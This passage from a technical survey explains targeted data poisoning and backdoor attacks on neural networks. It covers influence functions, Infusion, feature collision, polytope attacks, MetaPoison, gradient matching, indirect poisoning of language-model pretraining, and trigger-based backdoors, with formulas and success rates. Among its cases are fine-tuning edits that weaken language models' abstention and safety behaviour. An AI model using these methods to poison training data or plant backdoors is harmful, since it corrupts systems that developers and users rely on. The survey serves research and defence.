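| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
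| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, the differences among the low correlations mean little, but the PBRF's advantage is too consistent to be chance. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents the PBRF as a response to the poor performance of the original influence functions, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares its estimates with the PBRF instead of with retraining.

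It is doubtful that the PBRF is good enough for data poisoning, although Bae and colleagues suggest that it is good enough for this and many other uses of influence functions. Finding mislabelled examples requires only a useful ranking, but a poisoner needs to predict what happens when the victim trains on the altered data, often from random parameters. In these tests, the estimates did not predict the result. The error from the linear approximation also rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed more examples, which is a problem for an attacker who needs many poisons.

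### Estimates for language models

Koh and Liang used repeated Hessian-vector products, which are too slow for large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced them with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). This let them compute influences in models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with at most 300 million in earlier work.

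EK-FAC approximates $G$ one layer at a time and ignores the interactions between layers. Consider a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs. The gradient for the weight between an input and an output is the input's activation multiplied by the gradient at the output. Each entry of $G$ is therefore an average, over the data, of a product of two activations and two output gradients. If activations and output gradients are statistically independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Two small matrices are then enough, one with the average products of activations ($A$) and the other with those of output gradients ($S$):

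$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad (A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block of $G$ has a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about two million.

Activations and gradients are not independent, so this basic version, K-FAC, can get the curvatures wrong. EK-FAC keeps the principal directions of $A \otimes S$ but measures the curvature along each one from the gradients themselves. To apply the damped inverse to a vector, EK-FAC rewrites the vector in these directions, divides each component by its measured curvature plus $\lambda$, and converts the result back.

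Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the older method, with a fraction of the computation. But they measured accuracy against the PBRF and left open how well the PBRF describes real training. They expected the PBRF to miss large reorganisations inside a network, such as the formation of complex circuits. They also studied only some layers, and only pretrained models without post-training.

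They found that the influence on a typical output was spread over many training sequences, so a poisoner would rarely achieve much by changing one document. In the largest model, the most influential sequences often shared a theme with the output but few of its words, which might make effective poisons hard to recognise. But a training sequence had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

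Influence functions did worse in a later test. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. They then took harmful answers from the tuned models and checked whether the training example with the highest influence was also harmful. For Llama, it was harmful at least 92.5% of the time when half the training examples were, but at most 7.3% of the time when 8% were, which is no better than picking at random. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples instead gave 97.7%.

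One of the three explanations Li and colleagues offer is that damping overwhelms the Hessian. When the loss is flat in most directions, the damped inverse is nearly a constant times the identity matrix, so the influence function reduces to a comparison of gradients. Their results fit this explanation, since leaving the Hessian out made little difference. Another is the difficulty of telling when fine-tuning has converged.

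Li and colleagues' last explanation is that parameter changes do not track behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only harmful fine-tuning made it comply with harmful requests. This argument is weak, because influence functions also use the direction of the movement, and two equally long movements can have very different effects. Li and colleagues also did not test EK-FAC, and they assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones without retraining to check. Their results are a reason to distrust rankings from approximations that take little compute, but they do not establish how good EK-FAC is.

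### Infusion

Infusion, the method of Rosser and colleagues, is the direct successor of the 2017 attack. It uses the same formula for altering a training example, with the damped EK-FAC approximation $\hat{G}$ in place of the Hessian. The attacker chooses a function $f(\theta)$ to increase, such as the log-probability of the wrong label on the target image. For a training example $z_k$, the direction of the edit is

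$$g_k = -\frac{1}{n}\nabla_x \big\langle \nabla_\theta L(z_k,\hat\theta),\, v \big\rangle, \qquad v = (\hat{G}+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)$$

The vector $v$ takes the place of $s$ in the 2017 attack.

In their main test, Rosser and colleagues trained a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. For each target, they selected the 100 training images with the most negative influence scores, which they describe as the images whose removal would help the attacker most. They altered the pixels of these images in 50 small steps along $g_k$, projecting each result back into the permitted range, and left the labels unchanged. They then restarted from the parameters at the end of epoch nine and repeated the last epoch with the altered images. Koh and Liang retrained the model after every step of the edit, whereas Infusion computes all the edits from one unpoisoned model.

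They ran this attack on 200 test images with each of the ten classes as the target, 2,000 attacks in total, with a poison count of 100 and a poisoning rate of 0.22%. The probability of the target class rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average. The network chose the target class in 37% of cases, up from 10% before the attacks. The starting figure was 10% because one attack in ten targeted the class that the network already predicted. Of the other 1,800 attacks, 547 changed the prediction to the target, an attack success rate of 30%.

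Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. The choice of images matters too, because editing 100 randomly chosen images worked much less well. Replacing the 100 selected images with copies of the target image under the wrong label was more effective than Infusion, but a person checking the labels could notice the mislabeled copies.

The most serious limitation is that the poisons enter training late. When Rosser and colleagues restarted training from earlier epochs, so that the network trained on the altered images for longer, the effect generally shrank. This fits the findings of Bae and colleagues, because repeating one epoch from nearly finished parameters is much closer to the PBRF than training from scratch. It also limits the attack in practice, since an attacker's poisons would normally be in the data from the beginning.

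Rosser and colleagues also tested transfer between the ResNet and a simple convolutional network, computing the edits on one and training the other on them. The attack transferred weakly in both directions, though better from the convolutional network to the ResNet. They often saw increases of 0.2 to 0.5 in the target probability, but their charts show the best result for each pair of classes, not the average.

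The language experiments were less successful. In the first, a transformer with 4.8 million parameters learned Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter by a fixed number of places, and the attack was meant to make it apply the wrong shift. Rosser and colleagues directly edited the numerical vectors that represent the letters, which nobody could do by publishing text. Even so, the model usually stayed confident in the correct answer. The attack worked best when the wrong shift fitted a pattern the model had already learned. With a 26-letter alphabet, for example, it was more effective when the difference between the correct and wrong shifts was even, and so shared a factor with 26. With 29 letters, a prime number, it was less successful overall. Rosser and colleagues concluded that Infusion mainly amplifies behaviour already present in the model.

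The second language experiment used a model with 8 million parameters, trained on 2.12 million short children's stories. The aim was to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another. This time the edits had to be real words, and the method replaced about 19 tokens, roughly a tenth of the text, in each of 100 stories. The probability of the chosen animal rose more than that of the others, but it overtook the original animal at only 0.1% of the positions tested. The one edited story printed in the paper is visibly garbled. Rosser and colleagues say there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining or post-training.

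### Is it the choice, the prediction or the edit?

An attack like Infusion could fail because it picks the wrong examples, because it mispredicts the effect of an edit, or because small edits are too weak. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, published in September 2026, helps distinguish these causes. Its experiments used four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 64,000 fine-tuning examples. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

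For each model, the researchers used EK-FAC to select 1,600 examples that should strengthen abstention ("helpful") and 1,600 that should weaken it ("harmful"). They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers with refusals. After each change, they retrained the model with the data in the same order. They repeated the procedure with randomly selected examples.

Influence functions are supposed to predict the effect of deleting or upweighting training examples. But deleting or upweighting the examples they selected did not work reliably better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Rewriting the answers worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

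| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Choosing the examples is therefore not the main weakness of these attacks. Influence-based selection beat random selection in every row, and on OLMo2-1B it also had larger and more lasting effects than simpler methods, such as picking the highest-loss examples. A ranking computed on OLMo2-1B was generally still better than chance on the other three models, so an attacker might be able to choose examples with a small public model. The advantage was less consistent when the target behaviour was refusing harmful requests. When the researchers rewrote answers to make OLMo2-7B more compliant, the best influence-based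 selection lowered its safety score on one benchmark from 0.84 to 0.42, while random examples lowered it to 0.63. On another benchmark, random examples were almost as effective.

The main weakness is that influence estimates poorly predict the effects of retraining. They did not match retraining results in the image networks studied by Basu and colleagues and Bae and colleagues, or in this study when the researchers deleted or upweighted examples. When the researchers rewrote examples, the predicted sign mattered little, since rewriting "harmful" examples raised abstention just as rewriting "helpful" ones did.

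The kind of edit determines how much a wrong prediction matters. An invisible change to a photograph does not show the target behaviour, so it works only if the parameters move roughly as the formula predicts. A rewritten answer demonstrates the behaviour, so the model can learn it even if the prediction was wrong, but anyone who reads the example can also see what it teaches. The comparison is inexact because the abstention experiments changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and did not include small edits, while Infusion changed far less data and used much smaller language models.

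## How are poisons computed without influence functions?

The best-known targeted clean-label attacks after 2017 don't use the inverse Hessian. Some of them put the poisons close to the target in the network's feature space, and one simulates two steps of the victim's training. *Gradient matching* is the strongest of them against most networks trained from scratch. It is mathematically the influence calculation without the Hessian, and it computes poisons whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's goal.

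### Colliding with the target

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, began with the same victim as Koh and Liang, who freezes a pretrained network and trains only its last layer. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features that the frozen layers compute from an image $x$. The last layer receives only these features, so it cannot separate two images that share them, however different they look to a person. The attacker takes a base image $x_b$ from the class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and alters it until its features nearly match those of the target $x_t$:

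$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2$$

The first term moves the poison's features towards the target's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the base image. The attack alternates between taking a gradient step on the first term and pulling the image part of the way back to the base. If the base image is a dog, a human checker still labels the poison as a dog. The last layer then learns to classify the poison's point in feature space as a dog, and the target image, a fish, lies almost exactly at that point.

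For this *feature collision* attack, the attacker needs the frozen network but not the training data, and does not need to retrain anything. Shafahi and colleagues tested it on the dog and fish data with the same Inception network. They attacked 1,099 test images one at a time, adding a single poison for each, and succeeded every time. Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time with one altered image.

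Some of that gap exists because Shafahi and colleagues allowed larger changes to the images. Even their version with a fixed limit per pixel, which also succeeded every time, allowed changes of two brightness levels out of 255, while Koh and Liang's changes disappeared when pixel values were rounded. The victim network was also unusually easy to poison, because its last layer had more weights than there were training images and could fit every image, including the poison.

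One poison was no longer enough when the victim continued training all the layers. In a small CIFAR-10 network, the early layers adjusted until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this with 50 poisons made from different base images, each overlaid with the target at 30% opacity. The network then classified the target bird as a dog in about 60% of attacks. The overlay can be visible in some images, which makes the clean-label claim doubtful. The network started from pretrained parameters and trained for only ten more epochs, so the result is weak evidence about training from scratch.

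### Surrounding the target

Feature collision works badly for an attacker who has only a substitute for the victim's network, because a poison that collides with the target in one feature space may be far from it in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore surrounded the target with several poisons. Their *convex polytope* attack tries to make the target's features a weighted average of the features of $k$ poisons:

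$$\phi(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, \phi(x_p^{(j)}), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1$$

The points that satisfy this condition form a convex polytope with the poisons at its corners. A linear classifier scores $y_{\text{adv}}$ above another class wherever the difference between the two classes' scores, $w^\top\phi(x) + b$, is positive. If the difference is positive at every poison, it is also positive at any weighted average of them. So any last layer that classifies all the poisons as $y_{\text{adv}}$ also misclassifies a target inside the polytope. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels all the poisons and the target correctly.

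In practice the attacker can satisfy the condition only approximately, and so minimizes the squared distance between the two sides of the equation, divided by $\lVert\phi(x_t)\rVert^2$ and summed over all the substitute networks. Each network has its own coefficients $c_j$, because the target may lie in a different part of the polytope in each feature space.

Zhu and colleagues altered five ship photographs in a fine-tuning set of 500 images to try to make the victim classify a frog as a ship. They computed the poisons on 18 substitute networks and repeated the attack for 50 frogs. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time against each of eight victim architectures, while the convex polytope attack came close to 50% or exceeded it against most of them. When the victim trained all its layers, the success rate dropped almost to zero. Applying the convex polytope condition at several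 depths of the network raised it above 60% if the victim's architecture was among the substitutes.

The objective has a weakness, though. Once the target has just entered the polytope, nothing pushes it further in, and a slightly different feature space can put it outside again. The search for the weights is also slow, and computing five poisons took about 17 GPU-hours. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, solved both problems by setting every weight to $1/k$:

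$$\min_{x_p^{(1)},\dots,x_p^{(k)}} \; \Big\lVert \phi(x_t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \phi(x_p^{(j)}) \Big\rVert^2$$

The attack puts the target at the centre of the poisons, which leaves no weights to search for. It ran about 12 times as fast, and its success rate was on average 7.44% higher when the victim trained only the last layer and 26.75% higher when the victim trained every layer.

Aghakhani and colleagues also computed poisons against several photographs of the same object at once. These poisons worked on 49.56% of new photographs of that object, over 16% more than poisons computed from one photograph. This partly removes the attacker's need to know the exact input in advance, a limitation that Cinà and colleagues had pointed out.

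### Simulating two steps of training

A network trained from scratch has no fixed feature space in which to place the poisons. *MetaPoison* therefore returns to the bilevel problem and replaces the whole of the victim's training with two steps. Let $R_P(\theta)$ be the average loss on training data that includes the poisons, and let $A(\theta) = L((x_t, y_{\text{adv}}), \theta)$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the network gives the target the wrong label. Starting from parameters $\theta_0$ and using a learning rate $\eta$, the attacker computes

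$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\nabla R_P(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\nabla R_P(\theta_1)$$

Both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ depend on the poisons' pixels. Automatic differentiation traces $A(\theta_2)$ back through the two steps and shows which way to change each pixel. Researchers call this *unrolling* the training. Muñoz-González and colleagues had unrolled between 60 and 200 steps for deep networks and concluded that such networks are harder to poison than other learners.

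Two steps show only how the poisons affect one network at one moment in its training. In the *MetaPoison* experiments, poisons computed this way fitted the one network too closely and failed on networks with new random parameters. The attack therefore averages the attacker's loss over 24 networks at different stages of training. Between updates to the poisons, each network trains for one more epoch, and any that reaches the last stage restarts from random parameters.

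With 500 poisons among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images (1%), the attack succeeded in 40–90% of attempts, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes, while feature collision never succeeded. The attack was the first clean-label one shown to work on deep networks trained from scratch. However, these networks were trained without data augmentation, the random crops and flips that developers normally apply to training images, and adding it lowered the success rate somewhat. The researchers also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its architecture, and succeeded more than 15% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

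Unrolling also allows attacks that feature collision cannot perform, because the attacker's loss can be almost anything. In one test, poisoned photographs of birds made all 20 victim networks misclassify a target bird, but with a poisoning rate of 10%. A person could in principle avoid recognition in the same way, by submitting altered photographs of themselves.

### Matching gradients

Unrolling takes a lot of compute because every simulated step involves clean data as well as poisons, and the attacker repeats the process across many networks. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) estimated that poisoning ImageNet by unrolling would take more than 500 GPU-days, while its own attack took less than four GPU-hours.

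If the training data contained the target with the label $y_{\text{adv}}$, its gradient, $\nabla A(\theta)$, would pull the network towards the wrong answer at every step. A clean-label attacker cannot add that example but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points the same way. For poisons $p_1, \dots, p_k$ and the parameters $\theta$ of a network already trained on clean data, the attacker minimises

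$$B = 1 - \frac{\nabla A(\theta)^\top \sum_i \nabla L(p_i,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla A(\theta)\rVert \; \lVert\sum_i \nabla L(p_i,\theta)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $B$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues ignored the gradients' lengths because they vary a lot during training. Matching the lengths as well lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 61%, although it worked better on very narrow networks.

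The attack draws its base images from the class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and starts with small random changes to their pixels. It then makes 250 updates, each time changing the pixels to reduce $B$ and projecting them back within the limit. The attacker runs this procedure eight times and keeps the poisons with the lowest $B$. The parameters $\theta$ stay fixed throughout. Unlike feature collision, the objective includes the gradients of every layer, and unlike unrolling, it doesn't involve the clean images.

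Geiping and colleagues also proved when a victim who follows the training gradient will reduce the attacker's loss without intending to. Let $\gamma$ be the angle between the full training gradient $\nabla R_P$ and $\nabla A$, and let $M$ be an upper limit on how fast $\nabla A$ changes as the parameters move. A step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the attacker's loss if

$$\eta M < \frac{\lVert\nabla A\rVert}{\lVert\nabla R_P\rVert}\cos\gamma$$

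The angle must therefore be less than 90 degrees, and the step must be small enough not to overshoot. If the angle stays safely below 90 degrees and every step is small enough, training ends where the attacker's loss is flat. But this doesn't guarantee that the target is misclassified, and the attacker controls the alignment at only one set of parameters, while the victim passes through thousands of others.

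The poisons transferred well in experiments. The victims were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. 1% of the images were poisoned, with each colour value changed by up to 16 levels out of 255. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts, *MetaPoison* in 42.5%, the Bullseye objective in 3.75% and feature collision in 1.25%. Accuracy on other images fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

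Poisons computed without data augmentation always worked on victims trained without it, but worked only 32.5% of the time on victims trained with it. When Geiping and colleagues applied random shifts, crops and flips while computing the poisons, the success rate against victims trained with augmentation rose to 91%.

They then poisoned ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, and again trained the victims from scratch. At a poisoning rate of 0.05% and a pixel limit of 8 levels, the attack succeeded on eight of ten targets, with one victim trained for each. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an average class contains 0.1% of the images. All the poisons came from one class, so the attacker had to alter about half the photographs in it. Against Cloud AutoML, where the attacker didn't know the architecture, one of five trained models mislabeled the target, at twice the poisoning rate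 and four times the pixel limit.

### The link to influence

Suppose the victim takes one training step on a single poison $p$, moving the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L(p,\theta)$. To first order, the attacker's loss changes by

$$\Delta A \approx -\eta\, \nabla A(\theta)^\top\, \nabla L(p,\theta)$$

If the victim instead trains to a minimum $\hat\theta$ and $p$ then gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the influence function gives

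$$\Delta A \approx -\epsilon\, \nabla A(\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(p,\hat\theta)$$

The formula for a poison's influence has the inverse of the Hessian $H$ between two gradients. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix leaves the inner product that gradient matching tries to make large, except that gradient matching uses the cosine, which divides out the gradients' lengths. If *MetaPoison* unrolls only a single training step, differentiating the result with respect to the poison's pixels gives nearly the same direction as gradient matching.

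What the identity matrix leaves out is the resistance of the other training data. A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose the network sits at the minimum of a clean loss that curves 100 times as sharply along one weight as along another, with curvatures of 100 and 1. A poison then starts to pull with a constant gradient $g$ and a small weight $\epsilon$. As the weight moves, the clean data pull it back with a force proportional to the distance. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, a weight with curvature $h$ has moved by

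$$-\epsilon g \cdot \frac{1-(1-\eta h)^t}{h}$$

After only a few steps, the fraction is about $\eta t$ whatever the curvature, which again gives a multiple of the identity matrix, so gradient matching describes this early stage. After many steps, the fraction approaches $1/h$, which gives the inverse Hessian used by the influence function.

The choice between them can change which poison looks better. Suppose the attacker's gradient is 2 along the steep weight and 1 along the flat one, and there are two possible poisons, one with a gradient of 1 along only the steep weight and the other with a gradient of 1 along only the flat weight. The table shows how much each poison lowers the attacker's loss, in units of $\epsilon$, at a learning rate of 0.001.

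| Training steps | Poison pulling on the steep weight | Poison pulling on the flat weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.632 |
| No limit | 0.020 | 1.000 |

Gradient matching would choose the poison on the steep weight, which is twice as effective as the other poison at first. By the end of training, the other poison is 50 times as effective as the one on the steep weight. Koh and Liang's test without the Hessian, on images of the digits 1 and 7, failed in a similar way.

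Despite this, gradient matching works on victims trained from scratch, plausibly for three reasons. First, the one-step formula holds at any parameters if the step is small, whereas an inverse Hessian computed at one minimum may not fit the parameters that a new victim reaches. Second, the poisons return in every epoch, so they keep influencing the network as it changes. Third, dropping the Hessian may lose less than the toy model suggests, because the available approximations for deep networks are poor. Li and colleagues lost little by dropping it for language models. Infusion keeps a damped version, and its effect still weakened over longer training, though it used only a fifth as many poisons as Geiping and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

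This depends on the gradients staying aligned at parameters the attacker never saw. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment while training a ResNet-18. The average training gradient pointed towards the attacker's goal in every epoch with poisoned data, but with clean data it did so only in the first phase and then pointed away from it. There is no proof that poisons with small pixel changes must stay aligned. If the attacker could change the pixels without limit, the best poison would be a copy of the target, which is aligned at all parameters, and the permitted changes may partly reproduce this alignment.

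### The same attacks under the same conditions

The published success rates come from different networks, pixel limits and training procedures. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the original test of each attack, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of attempts in its recreated setting. Its success rate fell to 51% with data augmentation and a more common training algorithm, to 7% with pixel changes limited to 8 levels, and to 4% with a ResNet-18 as the victim. Flipping the target image horizontally also reduced it to 7%, which suggests that the attack would rarely work on a new photograph of the same object.

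The convex polytope attack had a success rate of 88% in its original setting. This fell to 16% against an unfamiliar architecture, but rose to 100% when the network was pretrained and fine-tuned on different data, as is normal in practice. The original settings therefore did not always favour the attacker.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that tests every attack under the same rules. Each attack gets 100 trials with the same randomly chosen targets and can change each pixel by at most 8 levels, and the victims train with data augmentation. In the transfer test, the victim freezes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and trains the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other test, the victim trains from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned, so the poisoning rate is 1% in both tests.

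| Attack | Original setting, recreated | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

The transfer attacks depend heavily on knowing the frozen network. Even for Bullseye Polytope, which was designed to transfer to unknown networks, the success rate falls from 85% to 8.5% when the attacker doesn't know the network. However, this benchmark lets the attacker compute poisons on only one network, and computing them on several at once helped both older attacks.

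The 26% for gradient matching is an average over three architectures. The attack succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, the architecture used to compute the poisons, and 8% of the time on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues had reported 90% on ResNet-18, but with a pixel limit twice as large and different targets. In their own run of the benchmark, they computed poisons on six networks, two of each architecture, which raised the average to 41% and the result on VGG11 to 35%. An attacker using this method has to guess the right kinds of architecture, but not the exact network.

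The ranking also varies by dataset. On TinyImageNet, with 250 poisons and training from scratch, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of 25 trials and gradient matching in 32%. With so few trials, the difference is within the margin of error, but it is odd that an attack designed for frozen features did so well against training from scratch on TinyImageNet and so badly on CIFAR-10.

Fixing the poisoning rate didn't make the results comparable either, and neither the rate nor the number of poisons alone predicted success. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. In the recreated settings, the success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%, while the convex polytope attack's fell from 100% to 26%.

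An attacker may not be able to control even 1% of the training data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results for each name. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class in a dataset with 1,000 classes would control 0.01% of the data.

### Teaching a language model a text it never sees

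Language models also learn by gradient steps, so a text could teach a model something it doesn't contain if its gradient resembles that of a text that does. Finding such a text is harder than altering a photograph, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. *Winter Soldier* (2025) demonstrates this kind of *indirect data poisoning* in language-model pretraining. The model learns a behaviour that the attacker chose in advance and that appears nowhere in the training data. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the poisons contain examples of the behaviour.

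Here the owner of a dataset adds the poisons, to trace the dataset's use. Suppose Alice publishes a collection of texts and suspects that Bob has trained a language model on it. Before publishing, she adds texts that should teach a model a secret behaviour she has chosen. Later she tests Bob's model for that behaviour. She needs to see only the model's top few predictions for the next token, while earlier methods required its numerical scores for all tokens, which a company might not reveal. *MetaPoison* had suggested a similar use for images, in which a copyright holder queries a model with a target that nobody else knows.

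The secret behaviour does not appear in the data, so Bob cannot find it by searching his training set. He would have to recognise the poisoned texts, which make up less than 0.005% of the tokens. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, that could still be up to 50 million tokens. An owner with a large collection could supply that many tokens more easily than an outsider who has to get poisons into someone else's data.

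## How do backdoor attacks work?

A backdoor attack trains the network to output the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the input contains. In the simplest version, the poisons carry a visible trigger and a wrong label. The network learns the connection easily because the trigger predicts the label almost perfectly and no clean example pairs the trigger with a different label. The attacker needs to compute gradients or simulate the victim's training only when the poisons also have to look harmless to someone inspecting the data.

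### Why a network learns the trigger

A small model shows what happens during training. Suppose a linear classifier gives each image $x$ a score $s$, and a positive score means the attacker's class. Let $t$ be 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be the weight on the trigger:

$$s = \theta^\top x + v\,t$$

With the logistic loss, $n$ training examples and a set of poisons $P$, the gradient of the average loss with respect to $v$ is

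$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial v} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in P} \sigma(-s_i)$$

Here $\sigma(-s_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the other class on poison $i$. Clean examples drop out of the sum because they have $t = 0$, so only the poisons change $v$, and each one increases it. The poisoning rate affects how fast $v$ grows, but with enough training even a few poisons can make it large.

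Suppose the ordinary features of a mislabelled poison give it a score of −5. Training keeps raising $v$, the weight on the trigger, until it is well above 5. At $v = 8$ the poison scores +3, and the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 95%. A new image that normally scores −5 also scores +3 if it contains the trigger. Without the trigger it still scores −5, because $v$ is multiplied by zero. Accuracy on clean images stays the same, so a developer who tests only on clean images won't find the backdoor.

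A real network isn't given $t$ as an input, so it has to learn to detect the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) found such detectors in its poisoned networks. A digit classifier had first-layer filters that detected only the trigger, and a traffic-sign detector had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was present.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) provide the most direct evidence that networks rely on the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, they measured the loss on their poisoned images throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss with the trigger was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, but the loss without it stayed high to the end, so the network had hardly learned to recognise these images by their content.

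This explanation applies to any feature that the network can detect and that clean data rarely contain, not only to patterns of pixels. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, list words, sentences and writing styles among the triggers researchers have used in text. They also describe an attack on models that process both images and text, in which the trigger is a mismatch between the two, such as a wrong colour in the description.

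### Stickers and sunglasses

Gu and colleagues first attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In each case the network assigned the attacker's digit to at least 99.9% of the triggered test images, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack worked at a poisoning rate of 10%.

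They then poisoned a detector of US traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed limit signs, including a real stop sign near their office. Its average accuracy on clean images was between 87% and 90%, depending on the trigger, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned detector. The worst drop was on clean speed limit signs when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. Accuracy on those signs fell from 88% to 76%, which a developer might have noticed by checking each class separately.

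In these experiments the attacker was a contractor who trained the network for a customer, and could therefore change the training settings as well as the data. Gu and colleagues adjusted the settings in some of the digit attacks to make training converge. Turner and colleagues later repeated the attack by poisoning only the data. On CIFAR-10, 75 mislabelled poisoned images out of 50,000 (0.15%) were enough for the attack to work.

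In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor its training data and can only add a few examples. They attacked a face recognition network trained from scratch on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They pasted the same purple sunglasses onto 57 photographs of various people and labelled them all with one person's name. The network then gave that name to about 90% of other faces with the sunglasses. Other glasses never activated the backdoor, so a developer is unlikely to discover it by accident.

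The 57 poisons were 0.01% of the training data, but they would make up about 11% of the images under a typical person's name, because the dataset had fewer than 470 images per person on average. The number of poisons needed also depended on the trigger. In one test, Chen and colleagues made the glasses nearly transparent in the poisons and showed them at full strength only at test time. With the purple sunglasses, 57 poisons were still enough, but black-framed reading glasses needed about ten times as many, perhaps because they cover less of the face.

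Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on photographs of five people wearing real glasses. For this to work, the poisons had to include real photographs of other people wearing the glasses. With sunglasses, 40 poisons were enough for a 100% success rate on two of the five people, but the rate on the other three stayed below 100% even with 200.

"Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning" (Chen et al., 2017) reports its most striking result, a 100% success rate with only five poisons, for an attack on face recognition. The poisons were slightly noisy copies of one photograph labeled with another person's name, and the network then misidentified further copies of that photograph. This was a targeted attack with false labels rather than a backdoor attack in the sense used here, because nobody had to add anything to the input.

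### Correct labels

Anyone who looks at these poisons can see that their labels are wrong, and finding some of them takes little work. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images by loss. Of the 100 poisoned images in that set, about 20 were among the 300 with the highest loss.

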